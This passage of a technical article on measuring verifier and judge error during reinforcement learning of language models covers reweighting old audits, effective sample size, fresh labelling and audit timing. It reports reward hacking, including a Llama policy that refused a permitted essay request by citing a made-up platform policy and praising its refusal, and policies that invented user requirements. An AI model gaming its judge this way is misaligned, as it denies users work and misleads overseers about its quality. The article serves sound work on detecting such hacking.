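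The mistake can also make the policy look worse than it is, as it did for Gemma. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of judges that grade web agents, models that complete multi-step tasks on websites. Recall was 84–88% on the shortest third of the agents' attempts and 18–48% on the longest, although the analysis doesn't establish that length was the cause. If training made a policy's successful attempts longer, a judge like that might reject more of them, and the old rates would understate the policy's accuracy. A fall in recall can also cancel the effect of a rise in the false-positive rate on the accuracy estimate. In the invented run with the loophole, a recall of 74% would make the accuracy estimate exactly right, but the precision estimate would still be 98% when the true precision was 81%.

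Researchers often lack the labels needed to check invariance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses Rogan–Gladen to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, with error rates estimated from 164 labelled pairs. None of those 164 compared two human reviewers, and the paper calls the transfer of the error rates to such pairs "plausible but untested". Applying published error rates to a training run carries the same risk because, as Gupta and Joshi note, almost all of them come from fixed sets of outputs.

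### Splitting the answers, and a check without labels

A weaker assumption is that the error rates stay fixed within each type of answer. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) formalises this for medicine, where a disease may become more common in some age groups than in others while its symptoms at a given age stay the same. Lee and colleagues suggest doing the same for judges, for example by using separate error rates for short and long answers and correcting within each group.

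Suppose a program can recognise answers that use the loophole in the invented run. The old audit found that these answers are always wrong. The false-positive rate on the other answers is still 3%, so the correction works there, and the combined estimate of accuracy is correct at 70%. Under selection alone, splitting the answers in the same way lowers the estimate only from 94% to 87%, because the verifier now also accepts far more of the ordinary mistakes.

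Finer groups would help if each had enough labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 groups, defined by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of the target answers fell in groups with at least five correct and five wrong examples, and the average error in accuracy was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, the error was still 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the target answers themselves reduced the error to about 2 points.

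Lipton and colleagues describe a way to test whether label shift holds without new gold labels. It reweights the old labelled examples to match the estimated class shares, then compares their features with those of the new examples. In the invented run, 2% of the wrong answers used the loophole at the audit. If accuracy were now 83%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate, and label shift held, about 0.3% of all rollouts would use it. The real figure is 12%, a difference that even a small sample would reveal. The test depends on measuring the right feature, and it could raise a false alarm if the policy's style had changed in a way that doesn't affect the verifier.

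### When old error rates are still useful

Random errors are the clearest case, but systematic errors that are hard to exploit may also do little damage. In the earlier illustration based on Zhang's programming exercises, where the false-positive rate rose by about 3 points, Rogan–Gladen with the old rates would give a final accuracy of 43% instead of the true 41%, and a precision of 89% instead of the true 85%. These estimates may be close enough for monitoring, though they overstate the policy's six-point improvement by almost a third.

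Auditing more often also limits the error, because the bias is proportional to how far the rates have moved since the last audit. If the false-positive rate in the invented run had risen by only 2 points by the time accuracy reached 70%, the accuracy estimate would be 0.7 points too high and the precision estimate about 1 point too high. How often to audit depends on the run. In the arithmetic experiments, near misses took over within about 50 steps.

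A few new labels can also help check whether the old rates still hold. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50–200 labels from each new policy to test whether an old calibration still gives the right average. In their experiment with language models answering Chatbot Arena prompts, the calibration passed for three policies but failed for a fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful. It overstated that policy's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

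In the invented run, Rogan–Gladen predicts a precision of 99%. A developer could label 50 randomly chosen accepted answers and reject the prediction if four or more were wrong. If the prediction were true, this test would reject it about 0.2% of the time, ignoring the uncertainty in the old audit. At the actual precision of 83%, the test would reject it about 98% of the time. Rejecting the prediction shows that the old rates no longer apply, but measuring the new ones also requires labels on rejected answers.

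## Reweighting old audit labels to match new answers

The gold labels in an old audit are still valid, but the current policy writes a different mix of answers. If it writes some answer three times as often as the audited policy did, a developer can count that answer's label three times and recompute the error rates. Survey researchers similarly give more weight to young people's responses when a sample contains too few of them.

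Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, reweighting does not assume that recall and the false-positive rate have stayed the same. However, the audit must contain enough of the answers that the current policy writes, and after long training it may contain almost none.

### Weights for individual answers

The importance weight of an audited answer y to a prompt x is

w = π_now(y | x) / π_then(y | x)

The developer gets the numerator by running the current policy over the stored answer and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. This takes little compute because the policy doesn't have to generate a new answer. The denominator comes from the training log or from a saved checkpoint of the audited policy. Both probabilities should reflect the sampling settings, such as temperature.

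Let g be 1 if the gold label is "correct" and 0 otherwise, and let V be 1 if the verifier accepts the answer. Summing over the audited answers,

precision = Σ w·g·V / Σ w·V

recall = Σ w·g·V / Σ w·g

false-positive rate = Σ w·(1 − g)·V / Σ w·(1 − g)

These estimates are called "self-normalized" because they are divided by a sum of weights. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) notes that such estimates work even when the weights are known only up to a constant factor.

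Suppose the matcher that rejects fractions is audited on 100 correct answers, 40 of them fractions, so its recall is 60%. The current policy writes only 5% of its correct answers as fractions and hasn't otherwise changed. Each fraction in the audit then gets a weight of 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, and each of the other answers gets 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. The weighted recall is 95%, which matches the matcher's true recall on the current policy's answers.

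The method assumes covariate shift. This assumption holds exactly when the verifier is fixed and deterministic and the gold standard is fixed, because the prompt and the complete answer then determine both the verdict and the label. It fails for majority voting, where the verdict also depends on the other answers in the group. If the mix of prompts has changed, each weight must also be multiplied by the prompt's new frequency divided by its old one.

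Verdicts on current rollouts can make the estimate of accuracy less noisy. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, give a weighted version of prediction-powered inference for any cheap measurement that stands in for an expensive one. Applied to a verifier, it is

accuracy = current acceptance rate + weighted average of (g − V) in the old audit

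Only labels that disagree with the verdict contribute to the second term, and an audit of 1,000 answers at the start of the invented run has about 60 of them. In simulations with exact weights and pure covariate shift, the resulting confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. When the relation between the cheap and expensive measurements also changed, some bias remained regardless of the weights.

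### Answers that the old audit missed

Reweighting can't estimate the verifier's error on a type of answer that is absent from the audit, because there are no labels to reweight. Every answer the current policy might write must have had some chance of appearing in the audit, a requirement statisticians call overlap.

In theory, language models nearly always meet this condition, because they give every possible sequence of tokens a probability above zero unless sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. But an answer with a probability of one in a billion almost certainly won't appear in an audit of 1,000 answers.

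Suppose the loophole in the invented run had been that rare at the audit, so that all the audited wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. Later, 70% of rollouts are correct, 18% are ordinary mistakes and 12% use the loophole. The weighted audit gives a false-positive rate of 3% and a precision of 99%, but the true values are 42% and 83%.

The weights should average 1 over the old policy's answers, apart from sampling noise. Here the average is about 0.88, because 12% of the current policy's answers have no counterpart in the audit. Self-normalized estimates divide by this average, which hides the shortfall, so the developer should check it first. The check needs exact probabilities, and if the weights vary a lot, an average of 0.88 could easily be noise.

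### Effective sample size

Even with overlap, a few heavily weighted labels can dominate the estimate. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size of 100 equally weighted labels is 100. If one label has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4.

The effective sample size depends on how far the policy has moved. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive an upper limit for n old rollouts:

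ESS ≤ n · exp(−KL)

Here KL is the divergence of the current policy from the old one, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). *Importance Sampling* (2015) contains a more general form of this inequality.

The real figure can be far below the limit. Suppose the log-weights follow a normal distribution with variance s² over the old policy's answers. The weights must average 1, so the mean of the log-weights is −s²/2. Under the current policy, the log-weights have the same variance and a mean of +s²/2, and this mean is the KL divergence. The average squared weight is exp(s²), so for a large sample

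ESS / n = exp(−s²) = exp(−2·KL)

| KL divergence (nats) | Upper limit on usable share | Usable share if log-weights are normal | Old labels needed for an ESS of 200 (normal case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 37% | 540 |
| 1 | 37% | 14% | 1,500 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.8% | 11,000 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.0045% | 4.4 million |

At a KL divergence of 5 nats, the effective sample size is about one for every 22,000 labels. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in fairly general settings, a sample of about exp(KL) is necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, or about 150 labels at 5 nats. Their result is approximate on a logarithmic scale, and the effective sample size is a stricter standard because very rare, very large weights can dominate the variance. By either standard, the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the divergence.

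Five nats is a small divergence for a long answer. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a 500-token answer reaches 5 nats with an average of 0.01 nats per token.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, tracked the effective sample size in runs that trained on slightly outdated rollouts, weighting each by its whole-answer ratio. With rollouts up to 10 or 12 updates old, the effective sample size eventually collapsed, and training collapsed soon afterwards. Even with fresh rollouts it was below the number of samples, partly because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. However, they kept it high at the same lag with a method that takes smaller steps whenever it falls, so a lag of 10 updates does not by itself eliminate the overlap between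 old and new answers. An audit is usually much older than 10 updates, though, and the auditor can't slow training that has already happened.

### Weighting by type of answer

A coarser method sorts answers into types and weights each label by how much more or less common its type has become. Grouping answers can only lower the KL divergence between the old and new answer distributions, so their overlap improves.

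In the invented run, 1,000 labels from the starting policy would include about 200 correct answers, 784 ordinary mistakes and 16 uses of the loophole. The ideal weights for the later policy are:

| Type | Share then | Share now | Weight | Old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 200 |
| Ordinary mistake | 78.4% | 18% | 0.23 | 784 |
| Loophole | 1.6% | 12% | 7.5 | 16 |

With these weights, the false-positive rate is 42% and precision is 83%, both correct. The effective sample size is about 295.

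That figure overstates how much the audit shows about the loophole, because only 16 of the labels are for loophole answers. Even if all 16 answers were wrong, up to 17% of loophole answers could still be correct, at 95% confidence. The effective sample size, calculated separately for each rate, is 200 for recall but only 96 for the false-positive rate, although the audit contained 800 wrong answers. An audit of 200 answers would have had about a 4% chance of containing no loophole answers.

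The current shares in the table also have to be estimated. A program might recognize the loophole, but nobody knows which of the other new answers are correct. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction only to the answers without the loophole recovers the 70% and 18%.

Weighting old audit labels by answer type assumes that nothing relevant changes within a type, whereas weighting complete answers does not. In this run, weighting only by types that a program can detect, such as "loophole", "accepted without the loophole" and "rejected without the loophole", puts accuracy at 57% and precision at 74%. Both estimates are too low because 88% of the answers accepted without the loophole were correct at the audit, and 99% are correct now.

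With selection alone and a multiplier of 20, the ideal types have the opposite problem. The verifier comes to accept 38% of ordinary mistakes instead of 3%, so weighting by correct answer, ordinary mistake and loophole would give a false-positive rate of 23% when the true rate is 51%. Weighting by verdict alone, which amounts to reusing the old precision, gives exactly the right rate here. The best types therefore depend on how training has changed the policy, which the developer is trying to find out.

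The same trade-off appears in other fields. *Mandoline* (2021) estimates a model's performance on new data using user-defined slices. It can give useful error bounds even when the old and new data barely overlap, but its bias depends on how well the slices capture the change. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) evaluates systems that choose among very many options, such as recommenders, by weighting features of an action rather than the action itself. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (2023) weights clusters of actions and uses a predictive model to correct for differences within each cluster. An auditor could similarly train a model to predict which accepted answers are wrong, though it would learn little from 16 examples of a loophole.

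### Weights from a classifier

A developer who can't compute the old policy's probabilities, or doesn't want to choose types by hand, can train a classifier to tell old answers from new ones. If it gives an answer a probability c of being new, the weight is

w = [c / (1 − c)] × (number of old answers / number of new answers)

where the counts refer to the classifier's training data. The classifier needs no gold labels, so it can learn from thousands of rollouts.

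*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tests learned weights on a model that predicts how a robot will move. The model's prediction intervals should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Without weights, this coverage fell from 90.2% to 55.0% as the robot's actions shifted further from those used for calibration. At the largest shift, coverage was 91.0% with exact weights and 90.9% with learned weights. The experimenters controlled the shift and knew its form, which made the weights easier to learn than they would be for free-form text.

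The choice of features matters a great deal because a classifier that can use any feature may give most of the old labels tiny weights just because new answers are longer or use more headings, even if neither property affects the verifier. In the mathematical model of *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026), each irrelevant feature that has shifted by an amount τ multiplies the main term of the error by 1 + τ²/3. Ten such features with τ = 0.9 would make it about 11 times larger. Weighting on a learned summary that keeps only the relevant feature avoids this increase. But leaving out a feature that does affect the verifier introduces bias, as badly chosen types do, and a small audit can't reliably identify those features.

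### Reweighting to retrain a reward model

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use importance weights to update the reward model. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers from the starting policy, with a label for the better answer in each pair. To keep it accurate as the policy changes, their method, OCRM, periodically retrains it on the same labelled pairs, giving each pair the weight

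w = [π_now(a) · π_now(b)] / [π_then(a) · π_then(b)]

where a and b are the two answers. Which answer is better does not depend on the policy, so the preference label drops out of the ratio. They prove a bound on the retrained model's error, which grows in proportion to the largest weight.

In the experiments, a larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarize Reddit posts, and the researchers retrained its reward model after every 100,000 training samples. Over three random seeds, its summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model won 89.6% of the time, compared with 80.5% for standard training. The gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 points.

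These results provide little evidence about importance weighting, because Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights almost completely. Raising each weight to a power η between 0 and 1 makes the weights more equal. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that a smaller η reduces the variance from large weights but corrects less of the shift. In the invented run, η = 0.5 would raise the effective sample size from 295 to 630, but the estimated false-positive rate would be 13% instead of 42%.

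The language-model experiments used an exponent of η = 0.001 and replaced the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% current probability. The mixture limits the ratio to 10 before the exponent is applied, so no pair's weight could exceed 10^0.001, or 1.0023. A pair that had become a million times less likely would still have a weight of about 0.986. The paper compares this exponent to taking a geometric mean of the per-token ratios, but for a 106-token answer, the length in the chatbot task, a geometric mean would use an exponent of about 0.009, not 0.001.

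Much of the gain comes from another part of OCRM, which changes the KL penalty to keep the policy near its most recent checkpoint instead of the starting policy. In a comparison with one random seed, standard training scored 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. The comparison did not include a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the remaining 4.2 points may come from retraining rather than reweighting.

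*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) later reported a much larger benefit on the same task with a different training algorithm: 57.6% with OCRM, from a single seed, against 21.0% without it. But it describes OCRM as retraining on the current policy's answers, whereas the original method reuses the old ones, so the two papers may have tested different methods.

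Computing weights for roughly 278,000 pairs took about 10 minutes on eight GPUs, so weighting 1,000 audit labels would take very little compute. This kind of flattening can help training, but it would leave an audit essentially uncorrected.

### Exploiting policies in Wordle

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, measures how the effective sample size changes when a policy exploits its reward. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word, and colored tiles show which letters are right. The flawed reward gave too much credit for yellow tiles, which mark a correct letter in the wrong place, so a policy could score higher by collecting them than by solving the puzzle quickly.

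The experiment used a small Qwen model and 156 possible words, few enough to compute every probability exactly. The author logged 2,000 games from a well-behaved policy that made a random guess 15% of the time, then reweighted them to estimate the average flawed reward of seven other policies:

| Policy | Effective share of the 2,000 games | Estimated reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training with small changes | 64% | 0.397–0.413 | 0.385–0.401 |
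| Trained on the flawed reward, but did not end up exploiting it | 48% | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Worse at the game | 12% | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Much better at the game | 3% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Mild exploiter | 0% | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Exploiter that solved more puzzles, but slowly | 0% | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Severe exploiter | 0% | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The estimates were accurate where the effective share was high. Where it was near zero, one estimate was far off and another was exactly right, presumably by luck, and nobody could have identified the accurate one without knowing the actual rewards.

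A low effective share did not identify exploitation, since the share also fell to 3% for the policy that had simply become much better at Wordle. A further comparison used an exploiter and a harmless policy whose weights had a similar variance. The exploiter still had a lower effective sample size, but that statistic and five others all failed a preregistered test of whether they tracked exploitation rather than distance from the old policy.

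The author also counted how many of the new policies' guesses the old policy would have made only as random exploration. The share was 15–16% for the exploiters and 12% for the policy that had got worse, but only 1% for the one that had got much better. An auditor can run a similar check by scoring current rollouts under the old checkpoint. This finds new kinds of answer even if the old audit has no examples of them. It would miss an exploit built from answers that were already plausible under the old policy, and the author did not test such an exploit.

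The exploiters may have been unusually far from the old policy, because seven attempts to produce one with reinforcement learning failed and the author trained them to imitate a scripted player instead. But a Wordle game has at most six guesses from a short list of words, while a language model's answer can run to hundreds of tokens, each of which can reduce the overlap further. The study also used a single random seed.

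## Drawing new labels from recent checkpoints

An old audit, even if reweighted, contains no labels for a kind of error that appeared after it. The training log contains the new answers and the verifier's verdicts on them, but Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding the new errors from the log without more labels.

### What a training log can't reveal

The log in their proof holds every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Because training responds only to the verdicts, even this log is the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. An alarm that uses only the log therefore goes off equally often in both cases. For example, an alarm that detects accepted errors 90% of the time would also go off 90% of the time when there are none.

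Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't show which ones. If a labelling marks some accepted answers correct and others wrong, reversing those labels gives a second labelling that fits the log equally well. A guess about any particular accepted answer is therefore right under one labelling and wrong under the other.

The proof assumes that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, that the verifier accepts every correct answer, and that neither training nor the monitor uses any other information about correctness, so it doesn't cover runs in which audit results change the reward. Allowing the verifier to reject some correct answers makes detection no easier, because the labels of rejected answers are then uncertain too.

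But the result only rules out a guarantee that holds for every labelling consistent with the verdicts, and developers can usually exclude many of those labellings. For example, someone who reads a program that just prints the expected outputs knows that it is wrong. A sudden jump in reward can also be a useful warning, but only because experience with other runs links such jumps to reward hacking.

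A second verifier adds information if the developer knows how its verdicts relate to correctness. If both verifiers accept every correct answer, any answer that only one accepts must be wrong. This is how the stricter checker for logic puzzles exposed the lists of train names. An answer that both accept may still be wrong, and the proof then applies to the combined log.

### Which answers to label

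Labeling answers from the training log takes the least work. These are the answers the verifier rewarded during training, and the log also has the original verdicts. The verdicts are worth keeping if the verifier is a model that samples its output, because a rerun might give a different verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, for example, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled from their judges at a temperature of 0.7 during policy training.

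Logged answers come in groups, and errors within a group tend to be correlated. At the correlation of 0.53 that Xin measured, 200 labels from 25 complete groups of eight give about as much information as 42 independent labels. Labelling one answer to each of 200 prompts avoids this problem.

Generating new answers from a saved checkpoint takes more compute, but the answers all come from a single policy, and the auditor can choose the prompts and sampling settings. It also avoids gaps that training leaves in the data. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, the policy gets no learning signal there. A run that discards groups with identical rewards would discard every answer in that domain, so an audit of the remaining answers would miss the error.

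#### Temperature

An audit at low temperature can miss a loophole that has only begun to spread and exaggerate one that is already common, because lowering the temperature makes the policy choose its most likely tokens more often. At temperature T, the odds between two tokens are their odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose a loophole depends on a single choice between two tokens, and the policy picks the one that leads to it 10% of the time at temperature 1. It then picks that token about 1% of the time at temperature 0.5 and never at temperature 0. If it picks the token 60% of the time at temperature 1, it does so 69% of the time at 0.5 and always at 0.

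The auditor should sample at the training temperature to measure what training rewards, and at the planned deployment temperature to predict the errors that users will see. If the two temperatures differ, each purpose needs its own sample.

#### Prompts

Prompts can come from the current training batch or from a fixed panel that the auditor reuses at every checkpoint. Only the fixed panel lets the auditor distinguish the effects of a change in the policy from those of a change in the prompts.

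Suppose accepted errors make up 4% of the answers to easy prompts and 20% of the answers to hard ones. If the share of easy prompts in training drops from 80% to 40%, accepted errors rise from 7.2% to 13.6% of rollouts without any change in the policy. Now suppose the policy also gets slightly worse, and the two rates rise to 5% and 22%. The accepted-error rate is then 15.2% in the current batch but 8.4% on a panel with the original mix of prompts, so the policy accounts for 1.2 points of the total 8-point rise.

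Liu and colleagues scored their checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts. A held-out set shows how the policy behaves on new problems, but it could miss an exploit that works only on training prompts, such as one that relies on a gap in a single exercise's tests. It also needs new gold labels for each checkpoint, because the policy's answers to the same prompts change. A reasonable compromise is to use most of the labels on the held-out set and a few on the current training batch, to check that the two are still similar.

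### Accepted and rejected answers

Labels on accepted answers give the precision, P. To get recall and the false-positive rate, the auditor also needs u, the share of rejected answers that are correct. With the acceptance rate p from the log,

recall = p·P / [p·P + (1 − p)·u]

false-positive rate = p·(1 − P) / [p·(1 − P) + (1 − p)·(1 − u)]

The value of u varies a lot between verifiers. *TinyV* reports widespread false negatives in a large set of mathematics problems, and the survey by Gupta and Joshi puts them at 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers. At the other extreme, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a language model that verified its own answers to olympiad problems. Almost every answer it rejected was wrong, but it caught only 9–13% of wrong answers, which its rejections alone would not reveal. Constraint checks on logic puzzles caught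 35–56% of wrong answers, and public tests for code caught 82–91%.

How to divide the labels between accepted and rejected answers depends on which rate matters most. In the invented run, after the loophole has spread, the verifier accepts 75.5% of answers. A random sample of 100 would contain about 76 accepted and 24 rejected answers, giving standard errors of about 2.9 points for recall and 7.0 for the false-positive rate. Labelling 50 of each would lower the standard error for recall to 2.1 points but raise that for the false-positive rate to 8.0, because most of the uncertainty about the false-positive rate comes from the accepted answers.

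An auditor can also label suspicious-looking answers at a higher rate, as long as the selection is random and its probabilities are known. The auditor then weights each label by the inverse of its answer's selection probability. Moya and colleagues use the same weighting to estimate how training should change, and they warn that small selection probabilities produce large weights and noisy estimates. The estimate doesn't cover answers that had no chance of being selected.

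### Pooling labels from several checkpoints

Labels from the last few checkpoints can be pooled to reduce noise, but the older ones describe an older policy. Let s be the standard error from one checkpoint, d the drift per checkpoint and k the number of checkpoints pooled. If the drift is steady and each checkpoint has the same number of labels,

expected squared error = s²/k + [d·(k − 1)/2]²

The first term is noise, which shrinks with more labels. The second is bias, which grows because the pooled labels are (k − 1)/2 checkpoints old on average. With 100 labelled accepted answers per checkpoint and precision near 90%, s is 3.0 points. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the formula, in percentage points:

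| Drift per checkpoint | Newest only | Newest 2 | Newest 3 | Newest 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 point | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 points | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 points | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 10.1 |

Pooling labels from three checkpoints works best when the drift is 1 point, but at 5 points, adding labels from even one older checkpoint makes the estimate worse. Reweighting the older labels could reduce the bias if the policies still overlap enough.

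The developer doesn't know the drift in advance and can learn little about it from the labels. The difference between two checkpoints with 100 labels each has a standard error of 4.2 points, so it can't reliably distinguish a drift of 1 point from one of 5. The developer can instead fit a straight line through the last five checkpoints and use its value at the newest. The standard error is then about 2.3 points however large the drift, provided it is steady. If drift suddenly speeds up, as it seems to have done halfway through the logic-puzzle run, the line's estimate also lags behind the verifier's actual error.

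The right amount of pooling also depends on which rate is being estimated. In the invented run with the loophole, precision hardly changes, so labels from the whole run would give a good estimate of its current value, but they would give a very poor estimate of the current false-positive rate.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

The log also holds verdicts on thousands of current answers that nobody has labelled. Prediction-powered inference uses these verdicts to estimate accuracy more precisely. It takes the verifier's acceptance rate and subtracts the verifier's overstatement of accuracy, measured on the labelled answers. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the current ones, the estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the verifier is. This guarantee doesn't hold if the labels come from an older checkpoint.

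Chen and colleagues also analyse a tuned version:

accuracy = share of labelled answers that are correct + λ · (acceptance rate among unlabelled answers − acceptance rate among labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the unlabelled answers. For yes-or-no verdicts, they show that using the best λ is equivalent, in large samples, to estimating from the labels how often answers with each verdict are correct, then averaging those rates over all the verdicts. A developer who has labelled answers from both verdict groups can therefore get the same benefit by calculating p·P + (1 − p)·u, in the notation above.

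The next table applies their variance formulas to the three versions of the invented run, all at 70% accuracy. It assumes 100 randomly chosen new labels and enough verdicts to know the acceptance rate almost exactly. The entries are standard errors in percentage points:

| Method | Random errors | Loophole spreads | Selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.9 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
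| Tuned version | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen with new error rates | 3.3 | 7.7 | 5.8 |

When the verifier's errors are random, the tuned version gives about the precision of three times as many labels. Once the loophole has spread, the verdicts are less informative, so the gain is much smaller. If the verifier comes to accept everything, prediction-powered inference gives the same answer as the labels alone, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is undefined because it divides by J, which is then zero.

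The verifier's own verdicts can't reduce the standard error of a precision estimate, because every accepted answer has the same verdict. Verdicts from a second model that checks all the accepted answers can. Suppose the second model rejects 80% of the accepted errors and 5% of the correct answers. In the invented run with the loophole, 50 labels on accepted answers alone would give a standard error of 5.3 points, and tuned prediction-powered inference with the second model's verdicts would lower it to about 3.6. Errors that both verifiers accept make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, since the gold labels still mark them as errors.

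Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) describe another method for very small samples in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They estimate the judge's two error rates and the model's failure rate together, keeping each error rate within an interval calculated from the labelled answers. This makes the estimates less noisy but adds some bias. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower than with the strongest alternative when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. Achieving a 30% reduction by labelling more answers would take roughly 43% more labels. Taking the intervals from an earlier checkpoint would be risky, because the current error rates may lie outside them.

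### Rechecking rejections during training

Checking can continue throughout the run if a small model supplies the labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels to estimate how often a rule-based checker rejects correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the small model rechecks about 10% of the checker's rejections.

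If the checker never accepts wrong answers, the false-negative rate is

(1 − p)·u / [p + (1 − p)·u]

For example, if the checker accepts half of the answers and the recheck finds that 20% of the rejected ones are correct, the false-negative rate is 17%. With 256 rollouts per step, there would be about 13 rechecks per step, and u would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. A developer would have to average over many steps, which brings back the tradeoff between noise and staleness.

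Cai and colleagues used the estimate to correct the training updates. Gupta and Joshi report that the corrected run scored 31.2 and the uncorrected run 20.4 in a test where false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gain over the rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model that does the rechecking. According to the survey, a model verifier in the same paper's tests on 500 mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rechecker with those error rates would label 44% of the rejected answers correct when the true share was 20%, and the estimated false-negative rate would be 30% instead of 17%. Prediction-powered inference could again correct this, using gold labels on a random sample of the rechecked answers.

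Because the method applies only to rejected answers, it can't detect a loophole that spreads among accepted ones. Also sending some accepted answers to the second model would make the check more useful for tracking drift, though that model might accept the same errors.

### When gold labels lose accuracy

Gold labels from a model can also become less accurate as the policy changes. Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as a reference judge to score answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the reference judge score the checkpoints.

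Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Both kinds agreed well with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Training against judges without reasoning produced ordinary reward hacking. The training reward rose to nearly the maximum while the reference judge's scores fell, so an audit with the reference judge would have detected it.

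With the reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. An auditor relying on those scores would have thought training was going very well, but when the researchers read the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, they found it had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on personal habits, it refused and claimed that a platform policy forbade such writing. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and a made-up policy that banned exactly this request. They found the same strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected.

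The reference judge's instructions already contained rules against manipulative answers. Liu and colleagues rewrote them to target this specific pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges pairs of answers on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 86.2% on the hard prompts. It wrote answers that included invented requirements and met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own.

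The reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning, which probably gave them some of the same weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues left out that stage, policies still exploited the training judges but no longer got high scores from the reference judge. Auditing with a model that helped train the verifier therefore seems unwise. Using an unrelated model is safer but not sufficient, since GPT-4.1 played no part in the training. Adding more judges may also help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier judges were so correlated that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

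People should therefore read some of the answers that the reference judge rates highly, especially after a sudden rise in its scores. If a trick appears in 5% of those answers, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. For the Llama policy, reading a handful would have been enough.

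## Deciding when to audit again

An audit measures the verifier's error rates on the policy at one checkpoint, so those rates start to become outdated as soon as training continues. A developer can schedule the next audit after a fixed number of steps or days, after the policy has moved a certain distance, or when an easily monitored signal looks suspicious. How long the developer can safely wait depends on how quickly a new kind of error that the verifier accepts can spread, and how common it has to be before an audit will find it.

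### How long a new error can go unseen

Suppose a new kind of error makes up 0.5% of accepted answers, and its odds double every 10 steps. The odds start at 1 to 199, so they become even after log₂(199), or about 7.6, doublings. The error therefore makes up half of accepted answers after about 76 steps.

An audit of n randomly chosen accepted answers includes at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is the error's share. With 200 answers, the chances are:

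| Step | Error's share of accepted answers | Chance that the audit includes an example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 1% | 87% |
| 20 | 2% | 98% |
| 76 | 50% | almost 100% |

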